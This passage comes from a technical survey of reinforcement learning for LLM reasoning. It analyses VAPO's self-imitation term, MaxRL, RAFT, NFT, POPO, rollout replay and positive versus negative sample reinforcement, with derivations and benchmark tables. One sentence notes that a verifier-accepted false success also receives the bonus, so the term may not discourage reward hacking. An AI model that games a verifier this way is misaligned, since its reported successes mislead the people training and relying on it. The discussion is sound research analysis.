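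Gong, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Segmental Advantage Estimation*, got worse results when they tried to reproduce VAPO. They found no public code that could reproduce its results, so they wrote their own version at Tencent, including the self-imitation term, and trained Qwen3-4B with it. Scores rose quickly but stalled after about 200 steps. Entropy had fallen too fast, which they suspect limited exploration. A simpler baseline that kept only VAPO's length-adaptive advantages did better. They changed several things at once, so the self-imitation term may not have caused the stall. Their version did not show the stable entropy that *VAPO* reports, but a smaller model or a difference in code might be enough to explain that.

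### The likelihood term as a bonus for correctness

It isn't obvious why a term this small should help at all. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers a prompt correctly, which is the sum of the probabilities of all correct outputs. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

$$\nabla p=\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

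where $R(y)$ is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. The last expression describes a simple procedure. The trainer samples fresh rollouts, treats their text as fixed, computes the gradient of the log-likelihood of the correct ones, and divides by the total number of rollouts. On average this gives exactly the gradient of the success rate.

The train problem from the first section provides a check. Suppose the policy reaches the correct answer, 60, by one route 6% of the time and by another 2% of the time, and fails otherwise, so $p$ is 0.08. Each of the three outcomes has an adjustable score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. Raising the first route's score slightly increases $p$ at a rate of 0.06 × 0.92 = 0.0552. The likelihood loss pushes that score up by the same amount on average. The first route comes up 6% of the time and pushes its own score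 up by 0.94, while the second comes up 2% of the time and pushes the first route's score down by 0.06, so the average push is 0.06 × 0.94 − 0.02 × 0.06 = 0.0552.

Basic policy gradient also estimates $\nabla p$, because with rewards of 0 and 1 the expected reward is $p$. *VinePPO* (2024) states that maximum likelihood training on correct responses is equivalent to REINFORCE with a 0/1 reward and no baseline (the expected score that most methods subtract from the reward). Adding the self-imitation term with weight $\mu$ therefore turns $\nabla p$ into $(1+\mu)\nabla p$. With $\mu = 0.1$, this is the same as raising the reward for a correct answer from 1 to 1.1.

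The bonus applies to any response the verifier accepts, so a false success also receives 1.1. This is a reason to doubt that the term discourages reward hacking, at least when the reward measures only correctness. If the training also rewards speed, the bonus shifts the balance toward correctness.

With correctness as the only reward, a plain bonus would have almost no effect in VAPO, because it would only scale the whole gradient. VAPO's optimiser, AdamW, divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so multiplying the whole gradient by 1.1 leaves the steps nearly unchanged. If the six-point gain is real, it probably comes from how VAPO's term differs from a bonus.

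### Where the equality breaks down

One difference is that the likelihood term has no baseline. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the gradient on average, but it removes a lot of noise. The noise is easiest to see on a prompt that the policy always solves. There $p$ is already 1, and a baseline would give every rollout a weight of zero, but the likelihood term still raises the probability of whichever correct texts were sampled. If two routes are equally likely and sixteen rollouts split 10 to 6 by chance, the term moves the policy towards the first route. The next batch is sampled from this slightly uneven policy, and nothing in the term pulls it back to an even split. The average movement is zero, but chance movements can add up until one route has practically disappeared.

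The likelihood term also differs from the PPO term when a batch is used for several updates. VAPO splits its 8,192 rollouts into mini-batches of 512, so the policy has changed before the trainer reaches the later ones. Under VAPO's clipping limit, PPO stops raising a token's probability after a 28% increase, but the likelihood term has no clip and can keep raising it. This may help the policy learn a rare but useful step, but it also weakens the limit on policy change that makes repeated updates safe.

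If the trainer kept fitting the correct outputs until the policy matched their distribution exactly, every correct output's probability would be divided by $p$, and wrong outputs would fall to zero. In the train example, the two routes would go from 6% and 2% to 75% and 25%, the same split that a policy approaches as the KL penalty shrinks to zero.

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that this kind of imitation gives the largest improvement possible within a limit, set by the data, on the chi-squared divergence from the policy that produced the data. This divergence is the average squared relative change in the outputs' probabilities. In the train example, the success rate rises from 0.08 to 1, and the relative gain and the divergence are both 11.5. On a prompt that the policy already solves 95% of the time, both are only about 0.05. Exact imitation of successes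 cannot make the policy worse, and it changes the policy very little where there is little to gain. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of decision problems, repeating the procedure leads to a policy that is optimal among the actions the initial policy could already take. The procedure can't add actions that the initial policy never takes.

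Both results concern the full distribution of successes, but a real batch has at most sixteen per prompt. Fitting those exactly would mean memorising their wording, the overfitting that Su and colleagues warn about. A replay buffer makes the mismatch larger, because the likelihood gradient of old successes no longer equals the gradient of the current success rate.

The likelihood term also ignores the value model's estimates for individual tokens. Suppose that a rollout makes a mistake, the value model's estimate of success drops from 0.5 to 0.2, and the model recovers much later and gets the right answer. VAPO computes each token's advantage over roughly the next twentieth of the rollout, so the mistake gets an advantage of about −0.3 (before any rescaling) and PPO makes it less likely. The likelihood term makes it more likely, because it is part of a correct rollout. *VAPO* argues that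 finer credit for individual steps is a major reason to have a value model, and the likelihood term partly counteracts that benefit. This matters less for GRPO, which gives every token in a rollout the same advantage anyway.

The last difference is that PPO's loss averages over all $M$ tokens in the batch, while the likelihood loss averages over only the $N$ tokens in correct rollouts. Relative to PPO's weight of $1/M$ per token, the likelihood loss gives each token in a correct rollout an extra weight of $\mu M/N$. With $\mu=0.1$, this is 2 when a twentieth of the tokens are in correct rollouts, 0.4 when a quarter are, and about 0.11 when nine tenths are. Imitation is therefore strongest when the policy is weak and weakens as the policy improves. Oh and colleagues found that lowering the imitation weight later in training helped on some Atari games, and VAPO's averaging has a similar effect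 without a schedule.

This could explain part of the difference between the two ablations. VAPO started from a base model that rarely succeeded, so the early extra weight was probably far above 0.1. Su and colleagues saw smaller gains. They started from a model that already solved most AIME problems, so the weight should have been much closer to its nominal value. But the two recipes differ in many other ways, and nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

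### Sixteen rollouts

For example, if GRPO uses sixteen rollouts of equal length per prompt and a reward of 0 or 1, Mroueh's formula gives the weight of each correct rollout. A plain bonus adds 0.1 to that weight, while VAPO's averaging adds 0.4 if a quarter of the tokens in the whole batch are in correct rollouts.

| Correct rollouts out of 16 | GRPO alone | With 0.1 added | With 0.4 added |
|---|---|---|---|
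| 0 | no correct rollout | no correct rollout | no correct rollout |
| 1 | 3.87 | 3.97 | 4.27 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.40 |
| 15 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The term helps rare successes the least here, although it was meant to make better use of them. A lone success gains 3% in weight, or 10% with VAPO's averaging. Each success on the prompt with fifteen correct rollouts gains 39%, and with VAPO's averaging its weight more than doubles. The totals are even more uneven because easy prompts supply more correct rollouts. Of the 40 correct rollouts on these prompts, one belongs to the hardest prompt with any success and sixteen to the prompt that the policy always solves, so the first prompt receives 2.5% of the term's total weight and the second receives 40%.

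The case for the term is stronger in VAPO than in GRPO. When the value model predicts success rates, advantages lie between −1 and 1, so a lone success starts with a weight of at most 1, compared with 3.87 in GRPO, and an extra 0.4 makes more difference to it. But the extra weight is still the same for every prompt in the batch.

On the prompt with no correct rollouts, the term has nothing to train on, and GRPO has no gradient either.

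On the prompt with sixteen correct rollouts, GRPO's gradient is also zero, but the likelihood term still raises the probability of those rollouts. *Seed1.5-Thinking* avoids this by discarding prompts that the policy always solves or always fails, as DAPO does. VAPO's seven changes do not include this filter. Su and colleagues found that removing such groups made progress on AIME steadier. Without the filter, reward grew smoothly but AIME accuracy fluctuated. They argue that prompts without a gradient dilute the others. If the self-imitation term was active in those runs, though, the fully solved prompts did have a gradient, which may have added to the fluctuation.

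Some evidence suggests that easy successes need less reinforcement. *GRPODropout* (2026) reports that deleting some correct rollouts that already have a high probability under the policy improves GRPO and eases entropy collapse.

### Dividing by the number of successes

A small change to the averaging would make the term give more weight to hard prompts. If $p$ is the policy's success rate on a prompt, the gradient of $\log p$ is $\nabla p/p$. Maximising $\log p$ therefore gives a weight of 16 to a prompt that the policy solves one time in sixteen, and a weight of 1 to a prompt that it always solves. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives both a weight of 1. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues built a training method, MaxRL, on this difference in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

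They prove that $\nabla\log p$ is the average gradient of the log-likelihood over successful rollouts alone. An estimate therefore needs only the successes for that prompt, divided by their number $K$ instead of by the number of rollouts $G$. If there are no successes, the estimate is zero. This happens with probability $(1-p)^G$, so on average the method gives

$$\big(1-(1-p)^G\big)\,\nabla\log p=\frac{1-(1-p)^G}{p}\,\nabla p$$

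With sixteen rollouts, a prompt that the policy solves 1% of the time gets a weight of about 14.9, compared with 100 under the full logarithm. The weight cannot exceed the number of rollouts.

The formula has a neat interpretation. The logarithm of $p$ equals the infinite sum

$$\log p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

in which $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that $k$ attempts all fail, or one minus pass@k. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the first term. Dividing by $K$ maximises the first $G$ terms. Extra rollouts usually just make the estimate less noisy, but here they also bring the objective closer to the true logarithm.

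To reduce noise, Tajwar and colleagues subtract the average gradient over all the rollouts for the prompt. On GRPO's scale, a correct rollout then has a weight of $(1-p)/p$, the square of its GRPO weight. For 1, 8, 15 and 16 successes out of sixteen, the weights are 15, 1, 0.07 and 0, so a fully solved prompt adds nothing to the update. Rare successes get more weight than under GRPO, and common ones get less.

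VAPO also divides by successes, but it pools them across the whole batch first. If rollouts have equal lengths, its term estimates the gradient of the log of the batch's average success rate. The logarithm therefore changes the term's strength between batches without favouring hard prompts within a batch. Averaging within each prompt instead, with $\mu$ still at 0.1, would add 1.6 to the weight of a prompt's only success, or 0.1 to the weight of each success if there were sixteen. This would fit VAPO's stated purpose much better, though it would still update the model on solved prompts unless the trainer also subtracted the average gradient.

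Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, place these methods in one framework by identifying the function of $p$ that each one maximises. Plain policy gradient maximises $p$, and training on filtered correct samples maximises something close to $\log p$. GRPO comes close to maximising $\arcsin\sqrt p$, which is steep at both ends, so it gives prompts with success rates of 1 in 16 or 15 in 16 about twice the weight of one that succeeds half the time. With the logarithm, a prompt with a success rate of 1 in 16 gets eight times the weight of one that succeeds half the time, and a prompt with a success rate of 15 in 16 gets about half.

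Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on image classification, where exact maximum likelihood training is possible. Plain REINFORCE made almost no progress from a low starting accuracy, even with 1,024 rollouts per image, while MaxRL came close to matching exact training when it had enough rollouts. They then trained a small network to navigate mazes drawn from a set of one million. MaxRL with 4 rollouts per maze did better than policy gradient with a simple baseline and 128 rollouts, and MaxRL with 16 rollouts did better than GRPO with 128.

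MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four benchmarks when Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems, using sixteen rollouts per prompt for 1,000 steps. Its advantage was larger when the models could make many attempts. A much smaller model, trained on grade-school problems for up to 50 passes over the same data, learned more slowly with MaxRL than with GRPO at first but did better with MaxRL after about 30 passes.

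These experiments are good evidence for giving rare successes more weight. They are weaker evidence about VAPO's term, because it leaves the balance between prompts in the likelihood loss unchanged. MaxRL also replaces the usual advantage instead of adding a second loss. Tajwar and colleagues tested it only with binary rewards and fresh rollouts, and they list PPO-style training, which reuses each batch for several updates, as future work.

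### Compared with a KL penalty

A KL penalty can be written as a change to the reward, which makes it easy to compare with the likelihood term. For each rollout the penalty adds $-\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give it. Suppose the first route to 60 has a probability of 6% under the reference model and 90% under the trained policy, while the second has 2% under the reference model and 0.1% under the trained policy. The penalty then subtracts $2.7\beta$ from the reward for the first route and adds $3.0\beta$ to the reward for the second. It therefore favours the route that training has made less likely, though only slightly when $\beta$ is small.

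The likelihood term adds $\mu$ to the reward for either route, regardless of the initial policy. In practice it mostly reinforces the first, because the second has only a 1.6% chance of appearing even once in sixteen rollouts. If the policy later stops producing either route, the term stops acting on this prompt. The KL penalty would still favour outputs more typical of the reference model, because it applies to wrong rollouts as well as correct ones.

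In the idealised case of fresh samples and a plain 0/1 reward, adding the likelihood bonus effectively weakens the KL penalty. The best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{R/\beta}$. A bonus with weight $\mu$ changes the exponent to $(1+\mu)R/\beta$, which has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $1+\mu$. A weight of 0.1 makes the penalty about 9% weaker, and a weight of 0.4 about 29%.

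It isn't clear whether VAPO combined the two. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), since updated to cover VAPO, describes it as including a KL penalty in the reward at each token. *VAPO* presents a KL-penalised objective as background, but its list of training settings gives no value for $\beta$. Su and colleagues trained their model without a KL loss.

A likelihood term can act as an anchor if it refers to a fixed model. *VinePPO* describes an example from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. DPO can lower the probability of the better response when the two are very similar. A variant called DPO-Positive adds a penalty whenever that probability falls below the one the reference model gave, which stays the same throughout training.

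VAPO's term could have a similar effect while the trainer works through one batch, since the correct rollouts are fixed during that time. If lowering the probability of wrong answers also lowers the probability of correct ones with similar wording, the likelihood term raises it again. This may well make individual updates steadier, but the protection lasts only until the next batch.

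## Training on correct samples alone: RAFT, POPO and replayed rollouts

VAPO adds a small likelihood term to a loss that already rewards correct answers, so the term's effect is hard to isolate. Several groups have trained models using only, or almost only, the likelihood loss on correct rollouts. Their results roughly show how much the term could contribute and what goes wrong when it dominates.

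### RAFT against GRPO and PPO

In each iteration of *RAFT* (reward-ranked fine-tuning), the current policy samples several answers to each prompt, the verifier rejects the wrong ones, and the trainer fine-tunes the policy on the rest with the ordinary NLL loss. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared RAFT with the usual reinforcement learning methods. They trained two models on Numina-Math, a set of about 860,000 problems, sampling four answers to each of 1,024 prompts per iteration. They tuned each method separately and tested it on MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, averaging over 16 attempts per problem. They left out AIME 2024 because its results were very noisy, which is another reason for caution about VAPO's six points on that exam.

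| Method | Learns from | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | correct answers | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | correct answers | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | all answers | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | all answers | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | all answers | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | prompts with mixed results | 56.4 | 28.5 |

Plain RAFT roughly matches PPO on the Qwen model. RAFT++ adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping to RAFT and finishes within a point of GRPO on both models. A gap of 0.2 points on the Qwen model could easily be due to chance.

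Xiong and colleagues also tried the ratio without the clip, and it did worse than plain RAFT. The ratio multiplies the gradient, so a token whose probability has already risen by half gets pushed 1.5 times as hard at the next update on the same batch. The clip stops this once the ratio reaches 1.2. VAPO's self-imitation term has no clip either, and RAFT++'s advantage over RAFT suggests that this is probably a weakness when the trainer reuses a batch.

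RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but its progress slowed sharply around iteration 100 and GRPO later overtook it. The policy's entropy fell much faster under RAFT++ on both models, and Xiong and colleagues think the policy stopped producing varied enough reasoning to find new solutions. Raising the upper clipping limit, as DAPO does, kept the Llama model's entropy steadier and improved RAFT++ late in training. This supports their explanation, although a higher limit also lets useful tokens gain probability faster.

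The KL divergence from the starting model also rose faster under RAFT++ than under GRPO early in training. This is evidence against the idea that a likelihood loss on a model's own successes keeps it close to the starting model. The faster movement isn't necessarily harmful, since it came with faster learning.

Like VAPO's term, RAFT provides no training signal from a prompt until an answer passes. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) points out that this may take many attempts on difficult prompts. If the policy solves a prompt 1% of the time, four attempts include a correct answer only about 4% of the time.

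### Prompts with no correct answer

The REINFORCE version in the table gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one −1, without subtracting a baseline. It did worse than plain RAFT on the Llama model, so learning from failures can hurt performance. Xiong and colleagues traced most of the drop to prompts on which all four answers were wrong. Removing these prompts improved the training reward considerably, while removing only the prompts with four correct answers had little effect.

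On a prompt that the policy never solves, every answer gets −1. The resulting gradients cancel out on average but add noise to each update, as with VAPO's term on fully solved prompts. GRPO gives these unsolved prompts no weight.

*Reinforce-Rej* removes prompts whose answers are all wrong or all correct, and otherwise leaves REINFORCE unchanged. It matched GRPO's scores. Also dividing rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, added little. Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO's main advantage over REINFORCE is that it ignores uninformative prompts.

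Filtering out prompts whose responses all receive the same reward helps, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. In the same paper, subtracting each prompt's average reward also gave those prompts zero weight, but it raised the KL divergence without improving the reward.

### What the failures contribute

Training on successes alone fell further behind at a larger scale. *NFT* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested a method equivalent to RAFT on the same data and infrastructure as competing methods. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the RAFT equivalent averaged 48.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 49.5% for GRPO and 51.2% for DAPO. Starting from Qwen2.5-32B, it reached 52.8%, against 59.9% for DAPO.

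The difference at 32B came mostly from the hardest tests. The success-only model was 14 points behind on both the 2024 and 2025 AIME but only 3 behind on MATH-500, and slightly ahead on AMC 2023, an easier competition. Its entropy tended to fall during training, while DAPO's rose. Training on successes alone still achieved close to 80% of the gain from the group's own best method.

NFT (negative-aware fine-tuning) is a supervised method that also uses wrong answers. It treats the policy that sampled a batch as a mixture of two policies, one that gives only correct answers and one that gives only wrong ones, weighted by the success rate. Given the sampling policy and its success rate, a model of the correct answers therefore implies a model of the wrong ones. NFT trains this implied model to fit the wrong answers, which makes the model being trained less likely to produce them. It averaged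 51.7% at 7B and 59.2% at 32B, close to DAPO. Chen and colleagues also prove that with fresh rollouts and suitable weights for each prompt, NFT's gradient is identical to GRPO's. Success-only training therefore falls short because it ignores failures, and a supervised loss that includes them can do as well as reinforcement learning.

This is consistent with the gradient identity in the section on VAPO, under which fitting fresh successes follows the gradient of the success rate only on average. In practice, training uses a few answers per prompt, often more than once, and failures then help separate what made an answer correct from what merely appeared in it.

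*The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how each token's probability changed after a single GRPO update. Nearly half of the tokens moved opposite to their rollout's advantage, so many tokens in correct answers became less likely. Removing the wrong rollouts from the update mostly stopped this.

Their explanation is that an update to one token also changes the policy's probability for the same token elsewhere. To a first approximation, the change in token $j$'s log-probability is

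$$\Delta\log p_j\approx\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_k A_k\,\langle g_j,g_k\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch, $A_k$ is the weight on token $k$, and $\langle g_j,g_k\rangle$ measures how much the two tokens' gradients agree. Looking only at the model's last layer, Cheng and colleagues show that this agreement is large mainly when both are the same token and the policy was unsure of both. For identical tokens it contains the factor $(1-p_j)(1-p_k)$, which is 0.25 if both had a probability of 0.5 but only 0.0025 if both had 0.95.

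Suppose a correct and a wrong answer to the train problem both begin "To find the speed, divide". When training uses both, the correct answer raises the probability of these opening words and the wrong answer lowers it, so the effects largely cancel. Only the correct answer continues with "150 by 2.5", so the increase for those words remains. Training on the correct answer alone raises the probability of the opening words too. Cheng and colleagues found that success-only updates mostly boosted template and formatting tokens, while GRPO shifted the emphasis towards words that carry the reasoning. They also sampled continuations to estimate how likely the policy was to succeed after each token. Tokens that GRPO had boosted led to success more often than those it had suppressed, whether they came from correct or wrong answers.

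### The argument for leaving failures out

*Beyond Negative Rollouts* (Xu and Fang, 2026) argues that explicit penalties for wrong answers are unnecessary. A hard problem has an enormous number of wrong answers, so a batch can penalise only a tiny fraction of them. A binary verifier also gives a near miss the same score as nonsense. The paper's method, *POPO* (positive-only policy optimisation), relies on the fact that probabilities sum to 1, so raising the probability of correct answers must lower the probability of others.

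A model with three possible outputs shows how this works. Output A is correct and has probability 0.2, while B and C are wrong and have 0.5 and 0.3. As in the train example for VAPO, adjustable scores set the probabilities, through a formula called the *softmax*. The gradient of A's log-probability is $1-0.2=0.8$ for A's own score, −0.5 for B's and −0.3 for C's. A step of size 1 changes the scores by those amounts:

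| Output | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.20 | +0.8 | 0.46 |
| B (wrong) | 0.50 | −0.5 | 0.31 |
| C (wrong) | 0.30 | −0.3 | 0.23 |

Both wrong outputs became less likely even though neither appeared in the loss, and the more probable one was pushed down more. Xu and Fang call this a "probability tax" and prove that it applies to every wrong output that has its own score.

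Correct outputs that the policy didn't sample lose probability in the same way. If C were a second correct answer, its probability would still drop from 0.30 to 0.23.

A language model also chooses one token at a time rather than scoring each complete output separately, so answers that begin alike share their early choices. Suppose the policy decides to divide distance by time 30% of the time, and then gets the arithmetic right 60% of the time. It produces a correct answer this way 18% of the time and a wrong one 12% of the time. If each choice is a softmax between two options, the same size of step on the correct answer raises the chance of picking the method to 63% and of getting the arithmetic right to 77%. Correct answers rise to 49%, but wrong answers by this method also rise, to 15%. Training on the correct answer therefore makes wrong answers less likely overall, but can make those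 that use the right method more common. A GRPO update that included one of these wrong answers would directly lower the probability of the faulty arithmetic.

### POPO's extra terms and results

POPO doesn't rely on the softmax effect alone. Its loss weights each correct rollout by its share of the total probability of the correct rollouts for that prompt:

$$w(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'\in S^+}\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}$$

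Here $S^+$ is the set of correct rollouts for prompt $x$. The weights sum to 1 for each prompt, so a prompt with a single success gets as much total weight as one with eight. VAPO's term lacks this averaging within each prompt. But within a prompt, answers that are already more likely under the policy get more weight, and for long answers the difference can be extreme. If two 1,000-token answers differ by only 0.01 in average log-probability per token, the formula as written gives the likelier one about 22,000 times the weight.

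POPO also adds an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01 and a similarity term with a weight of 0.1. For the similarity term, the trainer keeps a second copy of the model and, after each update, moves it a thousandth of the way towards the current policy. A small extra network transforms the policy's internal representations of correct answers, and the loss rewards the policy for keeping the results close to the copy's representations. This term is an anchor in the sense of the first section, with a reference point that moves slowly. After 1,000 updates, the starting model still makes up about 37% of the copy.

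Xu and Fang prove an upper bound on the gap between the policy and this copy. The two can still move far from the starting model together, so the bound limits how fast the policy drifts but not its total drift.

They trained six models on about 40,000 problems and measured pass@8, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. (Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that omits the division by the standard deviation and by answer length.)

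| Starting model | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | DAPO | POPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Math-1.5B | 50.2 | 51.2 | 50.4 | 53.1 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 57.0 | 58.4 | 57.7 | 59.9 |
| Qwen-Math-7B | 61.2 | 62.2 | 62.2 | 63.1 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 65.6 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 66.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.7 | not tested | not tested | 29.8 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 47.8 | not tested | not tested | 50.2 |

POPO generally beats GRPO, though much of its lead comes from exams with few problems. Its best-known result, 36.7% against GRPO's 30.0% on AIME 2025, is a difference of two problems out of 30. On R1-Distill-7B, it was slightly behind GRPO on three of the five benchmarks. Xu and Fang suspect that this model's entropy had already fallen too low for it to explore well, and that failures were more informative in this case.

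The ablations make it doubtful that POPO's gains come from leaving out the failures. On Qwen-Math-1.5B, full POPO averages 37.3 over AIME 2025 and OlympiadBench, compared with 33.3 for GRPO. POPO drops to 31.7 without the similarity term, 30.9 without the slow-moving copy, and 32.9 with equal weights for all correct rollouts, all slightly below GRPO. AIME 2025 accounts for most of these differences, so the exact order means little, but the anchor and the weighting seem to matter at least as much as the restriction to successes.

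The runs may also have changed the model too little to show the slowdown seen with RAFT++. Xu and Fang made one pass over the data at a tenth of the learning rate that Xiong and colleagues used.

### Replaying a whole training run

Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, tested how much a model can learn from a likelihood loss when an earlier reinforcement learning run has already produced good outputs. They saved every rollout from that run, then trained the starting model on all of them, correct and wrong, without labels to distinguish them. They made one supervised update per batch, in the original order.

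In the main experiment, the original run trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems for 1,000 steps with MaxRL, the method that divides by the number of successes. The table gives the gap to the final model in percentage points, averaged over pass@k for $k$ from 1 to 32. Knights and Knaves, a set of logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, had a separate training run. The GSM8K row covers grade-school mathematics and uses SmolLM2, a 360-million-parameter model.

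| Benchmark | Starting model | After replaying everything | After replaying only the last batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 4.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Knights and Knaves | 71.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| GSM8K (SmolLM2) | 22.6 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

Replay also stayed close to the original run throughout training, with an average gap of at most 1.1 points across four benchmarks. It worked for GRPO runs too. For the Qwen models, training repeatedly on only the last batch, 0.1% of the rollouts, nearly reproduced the result of 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. SmolLM2 needed the last 50 batches to come within a point of the original run.

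Training on wrong answers helps here because the original run used the verifier to improve the policy that wrote them. A model trained on the replayed rollouts learns to imitate that policy, including its improved success rate. On average, the model learns nothing from the first batch, since its own starting model wrote the text. The second batch comes from a slightly better policy, and so on.

A likelihood loss pulls the model strongly towards the policy that generated the text, as the effect of batch order shows. When Sheng and colleagues replayed the batches in reverse, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 57% to 70% in the first 100 updates, then fell back to about 57% as the model trained on rollouts from earlier, weaker policies. A replay buffer of old rollouts could have a similar effect, although keeping only correct answers should reduce it. Rollouts saved from a good policy could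 instead help keep the model close to that policy.

Replaying the original reinforcement learning updates worked much worse. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell almost to zero by step 100. Correcting for the difference between the two policies delayed the failure to about step 600. Sheng and colleagues show that, for a fixed batch, the replayed update maximises something proportional to

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^+\,\|\,\hat\pi)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)$$

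where $\pi$ is the policy that wrote the batch, $\pi^+$ is that policy restricted to its successes, and $\hat\pi$ is the model in training. The first part pulls the model towards the successes. The second comes from the baseline and pushes the model away from the policy that wrote the batch. While the two policies are identical it has no effect, but once they differ it makes the difference grow.

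A small likelihood term would not remove this push. If half of the rollouts are correct, the replayed update gives the correct ones a total weight of 0.25 and the wrong ones −0.25. Adding 0.1 to the reward for a success raises the weight on correct rollouts to 0.30 but doesn't change the weight on wrong ones, so training can still lower the probability of wrong outputs without limit. PPO's clipping limits this decrease within each batch.

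Replay did worse than the original policy in some settings. On a maze task, the original policy solved 25.2% of mazes on the first try. Replaying everything, with eight updates per batch, solved 23.8%, compared with 24.7% for replaying the last ten batches and 15.7% for the last batch alone. Sheng and colleagues also treated ImageNet classification as reinforcement learning, with each rollout a guessed label. Likelihood replay reached 56% accuracy on the first guess, against 60% for the original model, and came within one point of it with 16 guesses.

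Replaying only the correct guesses in the ImageNet experiment is the closest of these tests to a self-imitation term with a buffer. It fell up to 4.6 points behind the original at larger numbers of guesses, probably because easy images supply most of the correct guesses, an imbalance that also affects VAPO's term. A loss of varied solutions cannot be the reason, since each image has one correct label. Replaying the same rollouts with MaxRL's weights, which favour hard images, stayed within 0.6 points of the original.

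### How much the extra term could add

GRPO already trains the model on its own successes, and when Xiong and colleagues replaced its whole loss with a clipped likelihood loss, final scores changed by less than a point. Adding a small amount of the same loss to GRPO is a much milder change, so these results support a gain of about a point or two over GRPO at most, unless the combination works much better than either method alone. Su and colleagues measured a gain of that size in *Klear-Reasoner*.

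PPO leaves more room for improvement. RAFT++ beat it by 3.6 points on the Qwen model but only 0.7 on the Llama model. An unreliable value model may have held PPO back. VAPO's six-point gain from the likelihood term on AIME 2024 would be less surprising if the term was making up for errors in the value model, but VAPO had also done a lot to fix those errors.

RAFT++ was ahead for roughly the first hundred iterations, but its low entropy then hurt its performance, which suggests using the term early and reducing it later. Success-only training had its largest deficits on the hardest exams, where correct answers are rarest. Giving more weight to successes the policy already finds does little to reduce these deficits, unless the extra weight goes mainly to prompts it seldom solves.

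## What reinforcing correct samples costs in diversity

The slowdown of RAFT++ suggests that reinforcing correct answers reduces the variety that later training needs. To measure this effect, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) split the RLVR objective in two and trained models on each half alone in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. *Positive sample reinforcement* (PSR) raises the probability of correct rollouts, and *negative sample reinforcement* (NSR) lowers the probability of wrong ones.

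### Each half on its own

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH benchmark, with eight rollouts per prompt, and then sampled 256 answers to each test problem. Each cell gives pass@1 and pass@256.

| Method | MATH | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.2 / 96.9 | 6.1 / 46.7 | 41.0 / 100.0 |
| PSR | 74.1 / 91.2 | 11.6 / 43.3 | 62.6 / 92.5 |
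| NSR | 75.7 / 96.9 | 10.0 / 53.3 | 60.9 / 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 / 96.3 | 8.5 / 43.3 | 62.0 / 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 / 95.5 | 10.3 / 50.0 | 61.7 / 97.5 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 / 96.7 | 10.6 / 56.7 | 62.0 / 97.5 |

PSR improved first-attempt accuracy (pass@1) about as much as PPO and GRPO did. With more attempts per problem, it fell behind the starting model, and on MATH this happened from four attempts onwards. The MATH scores are the best evidence because one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. NSR uses no correct answers for training, yet its pass@1 was within a point of GRPO's on all three tests, and its pass@256 was at least as high as the starting model's. Entropy on held-out problems fell quickly under PSR and stayed close to its original level under NSR, with PPO and GRPO in between.

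The other model, Qwen3-4B, can reason at length before answering, but Zhu and colleagues trained it with this mode switched off. With the mode on, it solves 94.5% of MATH problems at the first attempt. With the mode off, training with either NSR or GRPO raised its score to about 94%, while training with PSR did not improve it. Zhu and colleagues conclude that PSR strengthens whichever way of answering already dominates, even when the model has a better one.

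### One token, two updates

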